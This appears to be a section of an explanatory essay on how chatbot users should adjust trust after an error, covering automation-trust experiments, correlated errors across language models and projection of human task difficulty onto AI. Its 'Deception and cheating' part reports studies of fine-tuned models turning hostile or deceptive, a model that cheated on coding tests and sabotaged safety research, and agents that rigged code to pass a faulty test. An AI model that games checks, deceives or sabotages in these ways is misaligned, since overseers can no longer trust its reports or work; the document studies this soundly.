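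A user can test for guessing by asking about something that does not exist, such as a made-up section of the state's landlord law. If the chatbot explains what the section says, it is guessing in the subject the user needs help with. A user can also tell the model that it may say it doesn't know. *Not One Belief* tried this with the same small model, telling it to abstain if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had persistently got right, so abstaining was weak evidence of an error. A definite answer was more informative, because the model gave one for 38% of the questions it had got right and only 6% of those it had got wrong.

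### Deception and cheating

The maxim about lying witnesses makes the most sense when the fault is a willingness to deceive, and language models can acquire something similar. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

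When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code had no such effect, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. The practice of secretly giving people something harmful seems to have spread to other subjects.

Later experiments found the same pattern with other training material. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance, and the models became hostile or deceptive in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during realistic training and also began to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated,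 but most of the wider bad behavior disappeared.

This research is of little use for judging an ordinary mistake. The researchers changed the models' weights through extensive bad training, while a mistake in a chat doesn't change them. They also started with the cause and observed its effects, whereas a user sees one bad answer and has to infer the cause. Properly trained models also write insecure code and give wrong medical advice, so an error of this kind is only weak evidence that a model's character is corrupted. A reply that expresses contempt for the user, or conceals something the model has plainly established, would be a much better reason to distrust everything the model says.

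Cheating by models in normal use is easier to study. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave deliberately flawed programming problems to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of the tests used to check the code expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that detected the test and returned the wrong value.

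Vaid then tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem. Some agents saw a record in which a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, while others saw an empty record. Each agent then moved on to a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the teammate's record cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

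Most of the carryover therefore depended on the conversation and disappeared after a fresh start. About a third of the agents cheated even without a bad example, so a fresh start did not eliminate cheating. The result also varied with the setting. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where the system never marked any work as accepted, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

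An AI agent's tendency to cheat depends partly on the model and partly on the situation. When Vaid added a sentence telling agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty team record cheated. These experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and others behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

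All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so the study does not show that an agent that cheats on code will also mislead a tenant. A conversation about a lease has no test to pass, so the reason for this kind of cheating is missing. The concern is greater when the agent does other work that someone will judge by a quick check, such as filling in a spreadsheet or confirming that it has read a stack of documents. A user who catches an agent cheating should stop relying on its reports of what it has done, in any subject, and look directly at the files, sources or test results.

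### What to check after a blunder

Asking the new question in a new conversation is a good first step, because it takes seconds and removes the influence of anything that went wrong earlier. It may also connect the user to a different server. It does not change the model's knowledge or training, so any habit of guessing or cheating will remain.

| Cause of the failure | Likely reach | Cheapest check |
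|---|---|---|
| Errors earlier in the conversation | Later answers on the same or a related topic; almost none on unrelated topics | Ask again in a new conversation |
| A weaker model or a technical fault | Every subject, for as long as the user stays on that model or server | Look at which model is selected, then try a few questions with known answers |
| Guessing when ignorant | Obscure details in every subject | Ask about something that does not exist, and look up one citation |
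| Cheating to pass a check | Other tasks that someone judges by a simple check, especially in the same conversation | Inspect the work itself instead of the agent's report |
| Deception learned in training | Possibly every subject, but an ordinary mistake is hardly any evidence of it | No cheap test is reliable; confirm important claims with an independent source |

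## How distrust spreads between functions and between machines

A user who does not run these checks still has to decide how much of the system to distrust. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people make that decision, first with factory and aircraft controls and more recently with AI. Some of their experiments test whether distrust spreads from one function of a machine to its other functions, and others whether it spreads from one machine to another.

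### A simulated dairy

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. Operators could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand. The researchers varied how accurately the pump worked and how accurately its display reported what it was doing. Operators rated their trust, and the researchers recorded how long operators left the pump on automatic, how often they stepped in, and how well the plant performed.

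Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the plant or to other systems. This pattern is sensible because a pump that works badly may well have a bad display too, while a separate component has its own parts and faults.

Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A chatbot's mistake about a car wash may lower trust in the same way, since it makes the chatbot look incompetent even though it does no harm to a user who spots it.

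Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt Muir and Moray's simulation and repeated their experiment with 12 male students, mainly to study how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust begins with faith in the machine, but Lee found that the machine's dependability best predicted trust throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, one of them with engineering students like those in the original, and also found that dependability came first.

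Lee's participants rated the pump's control and its display separately, which is relevant to how distrust spreads within a component. But the main conclusions of these replications are about how trust grows, so they neither confirm nor refute the finding that distrust in one component doesn't spread to others.

An older experiment supports that finding. In 1992 Lee and Moray (a different Lee) used a similar plant with two pumps and a heater. Participants completed 60 trials over three days, and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that the faulty part of the plant did not affect trust in the reliable parts.

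### Gauges and oxygen masks

Later experiments mostly found that distrust does spread between independent devices. Keller and Rice (2009), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, distinguished two responses to a fault. A person with *component-specific trust* loses trust only in the device that failed. A person with *system-wide trust* treats separate devices as one unit, so a fault in one lowers trust in all of them.

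*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, describes how Keller and Rice tested whether distrust of one automated aid spreads to another. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for signs of trouble. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could follow or ignore its advice. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered trust in the reliable aid on the other.

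With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half the system, so Rice and Geels used four gauges in a 2010 study, and Geels-Blair and colleagues used eight in 2013, with at most one unreliable aid. Distrust still spread, and in the eight-gauge study it spread more when the bad aid raised false alarms than when it missed real problems. According to Lopez and colleagues' review of this research, people typically lose less trust in the reliable devices than in the faulty one.

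The four-gauge study is the clearest evidence that people can overreact. Its participants received accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. Someone who knows a device's reliability has no uncertainty about it (sB is 0 in the updating formula), so another device's error should not change their expectation. These participants' trust in the good aids fell anyway. Such overreactions are harmful because people who distrust a whole system respond more slowly, perform worse and waste time checking devices that work.

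Winter and colleagues tested whether ordinary consumers do the same. They asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped and the pilot announced that the automation controlling them had failed and that there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the mask system, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen on a scale from −3 to +3.

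People who had read about the masks trusted all five devices less. Trust in most of the other devices dropped nearly as much as trust in the masks, and the statistical test did not clearly show a larger drop for the masks. Winter and colleagues consider this somewhat illogical, because the devices are independent of one another.

That judgment is a little harsh, because the same airline maintains all five devices. Suppose one airliner in 100 is badly maintained, and a false release of the masks is 20 times as likely on such a plane. A false release then raises the chance that this plane is badly maintained from 1% to about 17%, which is a fair reason to worry about the landing gear. But it is much harder to justify losing almost as much trust in the landing gear as in the masks, the only system known to have failed. The study also relied on an imagined flight, and people who rate five devices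 in a row just after reading about a failure may give them all similar marks.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because some tested more closely related functions than others. Muir and Moray found that distrust spread within a component but not beyond it. The gauges in the drone studies were separate, but they sat side by side and each had the same sort of aid, so participants may have seen them as one system.

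Distrust can spread between devices even when they look different. In a 2018 study that Lopez and colleagues describe, Kluck and colleagues gave some participants four drones that differed in color, wing shape and size, and distrust spread among these drones as it did among four similar ones. Participants could tell the drones apart but probably still thought of each one as a drone. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, since a video screen has little in common with an oxygen mask.

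Lopez and colleagues suggest two other factors. One is how much freedom people have. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a hard main task or a second task, and people under such pressure may have no attention to spare for tracking each device separately. The other is experience. Most of these experiments last about an hour, and the three that ran over several days are among the few to have found component-specific trust.

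The updating formula also predicts that distrust should spread less to functions people have already seen work. Someone who has watched a heater work for three days has a firm belief about it, which a broken pump should hardly affect. An airline passenger has never checked the flaps and has little evidence about them except the masks. So some of the apparent conflict between the studies may come from participants reacting sensibly to different amounts of evidence. The four-gauge study is the exception, because its participants had the information they needed but did not fully use it.

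Chatbot users have more freedom than a drone operator, since they can usually do a task themselves or look elsewhere. They may also have years of experience with chatbots, but that helps only if they found out which answers were right. A tenant who has asked ten legal questions without checking the answers has learned little about the chatbot's reliability in law.

### One voice or four

A chatbot presents all its abilities under one name. Lopez and colleagues tested whether presenting abilities this way affects how distrust spreads. In their study, 82 students with an average age of 19 used a simulated phone app that controlled the lights in four rooms of a house. On each trial, the app listed a brightness for each room, and the student could set it with a slider or leave it to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, one per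 room, each with its own name and voice.

For the first 12 trials, every assistant worked perfectly. For the next 48, the living room automation worked only 60% of the time, while the other rooms stayed at 100%. After each trial, the assistant reported whether it had set the lights correctly. After the first 12 trials and again at the end, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

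| Room | Trust with one voice | Trust with four voices | Use with one voice | Use with four voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 | 35% → 51% | 38% → 35% |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 34% → 52% | 36% → 35% |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 | 34% → 50% | 35% → 34% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room, but in the three reliable rooms it rose by about 20 points, the opposite of what happened with the gauges and the oxygen masks. Lopez and colleagues count the one-voice result as system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changes in the others. They cite an earlier study in which people also trusted a reliable device more once it was paired with an unreliable one.

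Lopez and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation. Students had rated perfect automation at only about 45 out of 100, so those with one voice may just have been correcting an estimate that was too low. The researchers doubt this because trust in the reliable rooms changed even though only the living room's reliability had changed. But 48 more trials without an error in those rooms ought to have raised trust in them.

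The students with four voices had the same reason to trust the reliable rooms more, but their trust did not rise. Perhaps the separate voices led them to judge each room on its own record. Or perhaps distrust of the living room spread a little and canceled out a rise in trust. Telling these explanations apart would have required a group whose lights never failed.

The students' behavior differed less between versions than their ratings did. With either version, they used the automation less after the fault only in the living room. With one voice, average use of the other rooms' automation rose from about a third of trials to half, and with four voices it barely changed, but this difference was not statistically significant. The task was easy, there was no penalty for mistakes, and nearly all the students were confident they could do it without help.

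A chatbot with one name and voice is most like the version of the experiment with one assistant. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that a failure in one subject will change users' trust in others, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that trust will fall in all of them. The students could see that the bedroom lights were right, while a chatbot user rarely gets such clear evidence about a legal answer. Chatbots also don't tell users when they have misunderstood a question like the one about the car wash. Separate experiments have studied how people carry trust from one subject to another when they use a language model.

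A company could copy the version with four assistants by giving its chatbot a separate persona for each subject. That might stop users from distrusting the legal persona because of a mistake about errands. But if the same model were behind both, the personas could also hide a shared weakness, such as a tendency to invent citations. A single name can also hide differences. When GPT-5 launched, the name covered several models of different quality. Users need to know which answers come from the same model, and names and personas don't reliably show this.

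### From one AI to the others

People also generalize from one AI system to others they have never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this, with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

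People who had read about an algorithm gave an average of 5.3, compared with 4.8 for those who had read about a person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues call this effect *algorithmic transference*.

Participants seem to have generalized more about algorithms than about people because they thought algorithms were more alike. In another experiment, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.6 out of 7, and that of people at 4.5. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. Participants who did better on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalized just as much as the others.

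Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the gap might have reflected participants' existing suspicion of algorithms in general. Two results count against this. The gap remained when the researchers gave both groups the same starting point by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such benefit calculations were wrong on average. It disappeared when they told participants that the failed algorithm or person belonged to a varied group whose members had little in common. If a general suspicion of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have remained in that case too.

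Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found the same pattern in four more experiments, each in a different setting. They attribute it to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. That belief is a good reason to expect the same system to repeat a mistake, but people must also assume that two systems are alike to expect the second to make the first one's mistake. This explanation therefore probably adds to Longoni and colleagues' rather than replacing it.

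In both sets of experiments, people judged other AI systems after reading about one that failed. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) proposed a survey experiment on whether distrust spreads more widely, so that people who watch one algorithm perform badly avoid unrelated ones. The abstract gives no result.

Distrust caused by moral failures spreads too. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, then rated chatbot or human assistants in general.

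The misconduct raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and for human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The two increases did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In a second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. An AI's misconduct raised the rating for all AIs from 2.5 to 3.6, while a human's misconduct left the rating for all humans almost unchanged at about 4.1.

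Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard that judges AIs more harshly. Participants' ratings of AIs did move further, but even after reading about the AI's sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. They also had decades of experience with humans and much less with AI, so one bad example should have changed their view of AI more. Deliberate sabotage is closer to a witness's lie than to a mistake about a car wash, so these results may not apply to ordinary blunders.

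### How often language models make the same mistakes

Whether people generalize too much from one AI to another depends on how alike the systems are. Longoni and colleagues think government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because each agency builds its own or buys from a different contractor, but they did not measure this. Researchers who measured similarity among language models found that the models have a good deal in common.

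Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

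Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 20% and 10%, two models with nothing else in common will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. This makes little difference to a user who asks a second chatbot the same question, because the second may repeat the first one's mistake either way.

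Tempting options can't explain why related models agree more than unrelated ones. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued since 2025, today's leading chatbots may make more similar errors than the models in these studies did.

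Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. So the belief behind algorithmic transference, that AI systems are more alike than people, appears to be correct for language models. It may still be wrong for the benefit calculators in Longoni and colleagues' news stories, which were not language models.

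The similarity matters in practice when many organizations use AI for the same decision. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those were presumably weak candidates whom any careful employer would have rejected, but if one model underrates an applicant, other models are likely to do the same.

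These findings justify some spread of distrust between chatbots on the *same* question. Suppose a user thinks an odd, easy-looking question has a 10% chance of being a trap that 85% of models fall into, and a 90% chance of being an ordinary question that 2% get wrong. The user should at first expect a given chatbot to fail about 10% of the time. After one chatbot fails, the question is probably a trap, and the chance that a second, unrelated chatbot will fail rises to about 70%. The car-wash question, which most models failed, was such a trap.

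When nearly every model shares a failure, it is weak evidence about how any one of them handles other subjects. A bug in one company's system, such as the one that put Thai characters into Claude's replies, is no evidence about other companies' models. People who respond to every AI failure by distrusting all AI on all subjects therefore assume that each failure is evidence about both other subjects and other models, which is rarely true.

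Shared errors make a second chatbot less useful for checking the first than it seems. Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time on questions with a single correct answer, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if both are wrong on 5% of questions, an answer they agree on is wrong about 3.4% of the time. That is still better than one chatbot's 10% error rate, but more than four times the rate with independent errors.

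Checking with a second chatbot sometimes offers no protection against the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of them. A chatbot from a different developer is somewhat better for a second opinion, but for a question about a deposit, the state's guide for tenants is better still.

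## Why an error on an easy task weighs more

Most of the experiments on how distrust spreads treated all failures much the same. Outside the laboratory, people tend to forgive a chatbot more readily for getting a quantum physics question wrong than for telling someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. A sound argument supports this reaction, but it assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines.

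### The argument from ability

Suppose half the people taking a math test are strong at math and half are weak, with these chances of answering correctly:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Strong person | 99% | 60% |
| Weak person | 80% | 20% |

Someone of unknown ability who gets the easy question wrong is probably weak, because weak people miss it 20 times as often as strong ones. The error raises the chance that they are weak from 50% to 95%. An error on the hard question raises it only to 67%, since strong people often miss that question too. An error on an easy question even lowers expected accuracy on another hard question more than an error on a hard question does, from 40% to 22% rather than to 33%.

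Carelessness weakens the argument. If everyone also carelessly misses one easy question in 20, weak people fail easy questions only four times as often as strong people.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging people the Ability Model. It places everyone on one scale of ability and all tasks on one scale of difficulty, as item response theory does for exams.

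Now suppose that chatbots also come in strong and weak versions, but the strong version gets 80% of questions right and the weak one 50%, whether people find the questions easy or hard. After an error of either kind, the chance that the chatbot is weak rises from 50% to 71%, and expected accuracy falls from 65% to 59%, so an easy error deserves no extra weight. A user who judged the easy error by the human figures would be 95% sure that the chatbot was weak and would expect only 51% accuracy.

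This mistake is an example of *human projection*, which means assuming that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for partial projection:

**Perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI**

If λ is 0, the user judges the AI without reference to people, and if λ is 1, the user judges it exactly as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that the user has only vague information about which tasks are difficult for AI and fills the gap with what they know about people. The vaguer the information, the higher λ should be. They therefore don't call projection an error in reasoning, although it can produce false beliefs.

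Tasks seem to have a rough order of difficulty for AI models, since Ho and colleagues could predict most benchmark scores fairly well using a single difficulty value for each benchmark. The argument from ability therefore still works for chatbots if "easy" means easy for chatbots. A model that fails a question nearly all other models get right is probably a weak one. The car-wash question was not easy in this sense, because most models failed it.

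### Losing faith in a machine that errs

Researchers found signs of projection long before chatbots. In a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, cited in Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some people and on difficult trials for others. On the difficult trials, people whose aid had failed on easy ones trusted it less and disagreed with it more often than people whose aid had failed on difficult ones. They also performed worse overall, because they overruled the aid on the difficult trials, where they most needed it.

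Errors on harder tasks can also drive people away. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and then saw the true results, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

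Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted how many airline passengers left each U.S. state, a task on which the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. The pattern also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

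Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Those who saw the model do better still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that made this comparison.

Some loss of confidence was probably fair. The researchers had introduced the model as sophisticated, and participants then found that it missed by about 23 percentile points on average. Their confidence in it fell from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. But relying on their own forecasts instead made them less accurate, because those missed by about 27 points. Seeing these errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. A forecaster who expects too much of a model should lower that expectation after seeing it err, but should still use it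 if it beats the alternative.

One result suggests that easy tasks also matter because people are confident they can do them themselves. In the second study, some people earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentile points of the truth, while others had to come within 5 points or were paid according to their average error. Those with the 20-point target chose the model less often. They trusted it as much as the others did, but had more confidence in themselves. Someone who sees a chatbot fail at an easy task likewise knows they would have got it right, and may take this as a reason to do other things themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a hard legal question, which they can't be confident of answering correctly.

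People do not always start out averse to machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe the evidence as mixed. In some studies, people relied on friends more than on software for recommendations of books, films and jokes, but in others they gave more credit to a computer. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves, but errors removed this advantage.

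High expectations may explain part of the reaction. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect machines to be flawless and so react disproportionately when one fails. The updating formula supports some of that reaction. Unlike projection, the schema does not require people to think that machines resemble humans. It would make any error shocking, whereas projection makes errors on easy tasks especially shocking. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary how difficult people find the task the machine fails.

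### Math problems and ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux ran such an experiment with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, from fourth-grade to high school level. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5.

ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems no matter how hard people found them. People did better than ChatGPT on the easiest problems and far worse on the hardest.

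These scores come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete. The leading models of late 2026 solve mathematics far beyond high school. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' study also got nearly all of the easy questions right, so how hard people find a question is probably a better guide to how today's models will do than it was for ChatGPT 3.5. The old model is still useful for studying people, because it did about equally well on easy and hard questions, which makes projection easy to detect.

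In the main experiment, 911 people each saw ten problems, tried to solve them, and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They earned more if their estimates were accurate. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

On average, people estimated that ChatGPT would solve 80% of the problems, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when its true rate was about the same at every level of difficulty. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in difficulty for humans. Estimates for a person fell about twice as fast.

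The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or that they thought of it as a person who was good at math. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of those who had judged a human and found that their estimates fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT. So the gentler slope may come partly from ChatGPT's reputation for math and not from any recognition that it works differently.

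The estimates also fit the idea that people expect machines to be perfect. People gave ChatGPT exactly a 100% chance of success in 43% of their estimates for it, compared with 14% of their estimates for humans. But only 3% of people did so for every problem, so most did not think ChatGPT infallible but expected it to be perfect on the problems that looked easy.

### How much an easy failure added

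The next stage measured how much one result changed these beliefs. About 800 of the people judging ChatGPT first estimated its chance of solving a very hard problem. They then saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people. Finally, they estimated its chance on the first problem again.

Beliefs fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. The approximate size of each effect, in percentage points, is Dreyfuss and Raux's estimate multiplied by the average gap in difficulty between the easy and hard problems.

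| | Judging a person | Judging ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall when the failed problem was easy | 11 | 5 |
| Extra rise when the solved problem was hard | 16 | 13 |

The effect that matters most for glaring blunders is therefore the smallest of the four. It was statistically clear, but only about half as large for ChatGPT as for a person.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that two influences may have worked against each other. Failing an easy problem is a stronger sign of low ability, but an easy problem has less in common with the very hard one whose result people were predicting. If people also judge by the similarity between tasks, failing a hard problem would seem more relevant. Similarity would also make the car-wash answer seem less relevant to a lease question, because the two have even less in common than an easy and a hard math problem. The experiment used only math problems, so it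 did not test that case.

### Trusting an AI with everything or nothing

Projection can also lead people to trust an AI too much. Someone who sees it solve problems that most people fail may infer that it also beats people at easier ones. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a user who projects fully will never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that is best. Good results on one task make the AI seem more able than people in general, so the user gives it both tasks, while bad results make it seem less able, so the user gives it neither. In the second case the user may never discover the mistake, because an unused AI produces no new evidence.

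An experiment with 117 people tested part of this prediction. It used blue problems at grade-school level, of which people solved 78%, and green problems at high-school level, of which people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose 60 times between the AI and a random person, 30 times for each color, and saw after each choice whether the one they had picked succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each color.

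The best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would produce 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1.

For half the participants, the AI had a human-like logo, was called Morgan, and seemed to type out its sample answers. For the others, it was a nameless "black box". With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% for the black box. Human-like features seem to encourage people to judge an AI by human standards, as projection predicts.

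Another possible explanation is that the black box made participants think less of the AI from the start, which could by itself have discouraged them from using it for everything. The difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux took these initial beliefs into account, but the groups were small. In an earlier sample, 309 people who did not know the school level of each problem were also less likely to use the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but they did not choose the best plan more often. A less human presentation may help only when people can tell what level each task is.

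### Two kinds of useless answer

The last experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of questions whose answers people have already approved, and shows the answer that matches best instead of writing its own. When it goes wrong, it gives a sound answer to a different question.

Some of these mismatches look much stranger than others. One parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, and Dewey explained where in the car to install one. Asked the same question in another conversation, it discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person in a hurry might make the first mistake and probably wouldn't make the second.

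Dreyfuss and Raux found five such pairs of answers in real conversations. Parents had rated both answers in each pair equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one mistake than the other. A new group of 905 current and expecting parents then read three good answers followed by two bad ones. About half saw bad answers with the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw bad answers with the less reasonable ones.

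Unreasonable mistakes caused an 80% larger drop in how often parents expected Dewey to be right, and a 75% larger drop in trust, than reasonable ones did. At the end, parents could take a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of parents after reasonable mistakes and 39% after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is the firmer result.

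Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the extra distrust was misplaced. Dewey always picks the answer that is closest by its own measure, which differs from a person's sense of similarity, and most of its answers are very useful. The parents could therefore miss out on a good source, but they may still have reasoned well from what they saw. If chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food also tend to make more mistakes of every kind, the stranger error deserves more weight. Settling this would require comparing many chatbots, and Dreyfuss and Raux studied only one.

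### A test that found little difference

A more recent paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find a clear penalty for easy errors. In the experiment, 577 U.S. adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong. Some participants saw errors on the simplest diagrams, with as few as three connected boxes, while others saw them on the most complex, with up to seven boxes and a fork or similar complication.

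Participants then saw new diagrams and said how much they would pay to use the tool on each. If they got to use it and it produced the right diagram, they won 50 cents. The method gave them a reason to bid what a chance of winning was worth to them.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw them on hard ones bid 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

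This result does not rule out an effect as large as the one Dreyfuss and Raux found. In their math experiment, failing an easy problem instead of a hard one lowered the expected chance of success by about 5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 cents when the prize is 50 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could well have missed an effect this small. By the usual calculation, their data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for easy errors to a penalty of almost 4 cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the kind of error could matter as much as two additional errors.

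Easy errors may also have lowered trust slightly without changing reliance enough to measure. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and these ratings fell significantly more after easy errors than after hard ones. The bids, however, also depended on how confident people were in writing instructions for the tool and how willing they were to gamble.

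Another explanation, from Anthis and colleagues, is that the pattern of errors was easy to learn. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, and the errors were grouped at one end. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could predict its failures as well as someone who noticed that it failed only on complex ones. People rely on calculators even though calculators can't hold a conversation, because they know what calculators can do. On this view, strange errors reduce reliance mainly when they make a tool unpredictable.

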